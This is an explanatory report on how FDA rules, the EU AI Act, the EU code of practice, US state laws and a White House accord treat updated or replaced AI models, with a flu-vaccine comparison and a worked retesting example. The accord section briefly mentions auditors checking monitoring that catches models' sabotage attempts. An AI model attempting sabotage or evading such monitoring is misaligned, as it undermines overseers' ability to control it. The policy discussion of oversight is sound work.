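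A maker needs a new application for a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, such as using the clot detector to look for tumours. It may also need one if it makes a planned change but departs from the agreed tests in a way that could affect safety. Revising the plan usually requires one too, because otherwise a maker could lower the pass mark after a failure.

Even with a fixed pass mark, an inadequate version can pass by luck. Suppose the maker retrains the program ten times, none of the versions is good enough, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If those chances are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version will pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test scans after a failure.

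González and colleagues also point out that the US and EU rules both call for monitoring after release, but neither defines what counts as better or worse performance. For example, a new version might find more clots in men and fewer in women. The maker has to decide before approval how it would weigh that result, and two makers could choose differently.

The law also specifies which version of a device is the standard for later devices. Many makers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA approved, without any changes later made under the plan. This prevents a series of small declines from lowering the standard, but it can mean that a new device only has to match a version that hospitals stopped using years ago.

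### Devices that run on another company's model

The FDA's method suits the clot detector because its maker controls the model. The maker has the training data, decides when to retrain, and can keep the old version running as long as it likes. A company that builds a device on OpenAI's GPT-4o has none of these advantages.

Such a company can't describe the next model in advance, because OpenAI hasn't told it what the next model will be. It also can't show that its test cases are absent from the training data. If it uses an alias, the model can change without the company deciding to change it. González and colleagues also say that any output should be reproducible from the input and the product version, which becomes impossible once the provider shuts the model down.

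The problem is most serious when the successor fails the test. The maker of the clot detector can keep the old version, but the company using GPT-4o can't, because OpenAI announced on 14 October that it would shut the model down on 14 January, 92 days later. The FDA's target for deciding on an ordinary application based on equivalence is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant. The company would have had to choose a replacement, test it and apply within two days to avoid taking its device off the market until the FDA decided.

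A change control plan could help if it covered replacing the model and required any successor to pass a bridging test. But a plan that allows any future model that passes is close to the open-ended kind that the FDA discourages, and a test designed around GPT-4o's weaknesses could miss new ones. A safer choice for a medical device is an open-weight model that the company runs itself, or a contract that keeps the old model available until the FDA has approved its replacement.

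### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. An outside body assesses some systems, but providers assess many themselves.

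The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications. This exception serves much the same purpose as the FDA's plan.

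Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and replaces the underlying model with one it had not planned for. If the tool becomes less accurate for older applicants, the change may affect compliance and require a new assessment. But the company won't know whether accuracy has changed until it tests the new model. The definition therefore works only if providers test unplanned changes before deciding that no assessment is necessary, and a provider that wants to avoid an assessment has a reason to test less thoroughly.

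The European Commission planned guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. A useful guideline would specify whether replacing the underlying model is normally a substantial modification, and what test could show that a particular replacement isn't.

Most of these duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments dated 27 July 2026 in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). According to the legal site NetLaw, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI linked to products that other EU laws already regulate.

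The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties for such systems take effect, until their design changes significantly. This spares providers from reassessing everything at once, but it also gives a company with an old hiring tool a reason to avoid changing its design, even if a newer model would treat applicants more fairly.

### Safety reports on general-purpose models

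The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer's work on a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. One legal "model" can therefore include several snapshots that behave differently, which makes the rules for updating its safety evidence important.

Those rules are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which covers the most capable models. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

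A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model answers, a new kind of use, a serious incident, and evidence that the original tests were poor. If the developer is making the change, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before release.

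A developer must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models. The code allows the three exceptions that OpenAI copied into its own framework. One applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, in which case the developer also doesn't need outside evaluators for the relevant risk.

The reference model must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, and the developer must have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The developer must know it well, which is easiest if it built the model. The new model must then meet three conditions:

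- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

These conditions are much stricter than a comparison of general capability. For example, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar general scores, but Astra scores far higher on recent software flaws, so its developer could not use Sol as the reference for cyberattacks. The exception will mostly help developers release cheaper or smaller models, since a new flagship usually scores higher on at least one dangerous capability.

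The benchmark condition is weak if the reference model already scores close to 100%, because a more dangerous successor can't score much higher. Admitting models from before July 2025 is also generous. GPT-4o could qualify even though it never went through the code's assessment, and outsiders will soon have no ordinary way to check a comparison with it.

### State laws and the White House accord

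The US has no general federal law on frontier models, so the binding rules come from states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in them.

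Large developers must review their general safety framework every year and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law therefore ties some evidence to a version and some to a date. It doesn't define "substantially modified", so a developer that releases a new snapshot every few weeks has a good deal of freedom to decide which snapshots need a report.

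New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar publication duties and allows 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state approves models before release. Both laws could be short-lived because the White House has proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws. The framework had not become law by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

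The federal government has relied on voluntary measures instead. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order in June set up a system for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Early vetting leaves time to fix problems, but a model can still change just before launch, as GPT-6.2 did. The government could therefore vet one version and the public receive another. It is hard to know whether the system deals with this, because in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to publish the system's rules.

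On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent board committee oversees all of this. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

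The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced the following deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set a minimum standard for its own controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors check that it is keeping to the accord |

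These dates apply to companies, not to individual models. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, and none of the commitments requires a new audit when a company replaces its flagship model. If an auditor starts in January and reports in May, its findings could describe controls on a model the company has since replaced.

Replacing a model affects some findings less than others. If an auditor finds that alerts about dangerous behaviour go to a team with no power to stop a training run, a new model wouldn't change that. But a finding that the monitoring catches 95% of sabotage attempts applies to the models tested, so the report should name them.

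Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from formal standards, but the objection is sound. She also mentions a new commercial certification for AI agents with quarterly retesting, which comes closer than a single audit to keeping evidence current as a product changes.

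The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Legal force | What the evidence is tied to |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Binding once approved | The approved version, plus planned changes that pass their tests |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | The assessed version, until a substantial modification |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports binding duties | The model and its material changes, with a six-month check |
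| California's law | Binding since January 2026 | New or substantially modified models, with yearly and quarterly duties |
| New York's law | Binding from January 2027 | Mainly new or substantially modified models |
| June executive order | Voluntary | A version of the model before release |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Dates for the company, with no link to a version |

### The annual influenza vaccine

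The influenza vaccine changes every year without a new trial of whether it works. Influenza viruses mutate, so the World Health Organization recommends strains for the northern winter each February, and manufacturers have about six months to produce the vaccine. A trial that measured protection would have to run through the winter, and the next vaccine would be due by the time it ended. Regulators instead accept the new strains if the manufacturer uses its approved process and the vaccine passes laboratory tests.

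Each year's influenza vaccine may not work as well as the last. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that vaccination cut the risk of needing a doctor for influenza by 60% in 2010–11 but by only 19% in 2014–15. Regulators tolerate the variation because last year's vaccine may be a worse match for the virus than the new one, and because health agencies measure the effect every winter.

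Only some of the conditions that make this reasonable hold for AI:

| Condition | Influenza vaccine | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The change is small and well understood | Usually a new strain in the same process | True of some updates, but a new model may have different data, training and design |
| A quick test predicts the real effect | Partly, through vaccine strength and antibody levels | Largely unknown for effects on patients or users |
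| Past changes are a guide to the next one | Decades of yearly changes | A few replacements, often with new training methods |
| Someone measures the effect in use | Yes, every winter | Rarely, and incident reports don't give a failure rate |
| Waiting makes the old version worse | Yes, because the virus changes | Sometimes, for instance when attackers find a new jailbreak |

The comparison fits best for a narrow update that the maker controls, such as retraining the clot detector on scans from a new machine. It fits poorly for replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna, which is more like a vaccine maker changing its manufacturing process. Regulators ask for more evidence for such a change.

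European regulators used to require a small trial of each year's flu vaccine, in about 50 younger and 50 older adults. They dropped the requirement in the mid-2010s because the antibody results did little to predict how well the vaccine would protect people, and asked for closer safety monitoring instead. Bridging tests for AI, which are quick tests of a successor model, could have the same fault. If a bridging test doesn't predict how the successor performs in a clinic, requiring one for every new model adds work without making patients safer.

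Monitoring can also catch harms that no feasible trial would have found. Before the 2009 swine flu pandemic, EU regulators approved the vaccine Pandemrix with a bird flu strain, expecting the manufacturer to replace it with the pandemic strain once that was known. In 2010, doctors in Finland and Sweden noticed cases of narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, in vaccinated children and teenagers. The effect was too rare for an ordinary pre-approval trial to detect.

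### How much retesting to require

Those who want lighter rules argue that delaying a fix can also harm people. González and colleagues report that in July 2023 only 7 of 35 European bodies that assess medical devices were offering audits within a year. A company that had found a fault in its clot detector might have needed more than a year to get a corrected version to hospitals. González and colleagues add that start-ups struggle most with the cost and may put off updates because of it. Desai similarly says that audits under the accord could become too expensive for small developers. California deals with this by placing its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues, although a small company's model can also be dangerous.

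The case for stricter rules is that an approval means little if the product it describes is no longer sold. Randomised trials of medical AI already test models that are typically seven quarters old when the results come out. If regulators let the approval carry over to each successor, doctors may think a trial supports a tool it never tested. Companies also have an incentive to call a change minor, and a regulator that sees only their summaries can't easily disagree.

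The best rule depends on how often updates do harm and how quickly someone notices. Suppose hospitals use the clot detector on 1,000 patients with clots each month, and it misses 8% of them. An update will probably reduce this to 5%, but there is some chance that it will raise it to 20%. If the update turns out to be harmful, the company restores the old version as soon as it finds out. Over a year, the expected reduction in missed clots would be:

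| Rule | If 10% of updates are harmful | If 30% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once, and notice harm after six months | 252 | 36 |
| Release at once, and notice harm after one month | 312 | 216 |
| Test for one month first, and catch every harmful update | 297 | 231 |
| Wait six months for approval, and catch every harmful update | 162 | 126 |

In the first row, for example, a good update prevents 30 missed clots a month for a year, and a harmful one causes 120 more a month for six months (0.9 × 360 − 0.1 × 720 = 252). The six-month approval does worse than the one-month test in both columns because it catches the same harmful updates and delays the good ones for longer. Releasing without a test is best only if harmful updates are rare and monitoring is fast.

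Real tests miss some harmful updates, and a longer review might catch more of them. The figures also assume that every missed clot matters equally and that the harm can be reversed. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a single failure might outweigh years of benefits, so a long review before release is much easier to justify.

For most medical updates, the calculation favours short tests with fixed pass marks, which is roughly what the FDA's plans provide. It also depends on whether the company can restore the old version. A device maker that has moved from GPT-4o to a successor will not be able to restore GPT-4o after 14 January, so its regulator has good reason to insist on a test before the switch, even for a change that would need only monitoring if the maker had its own model.
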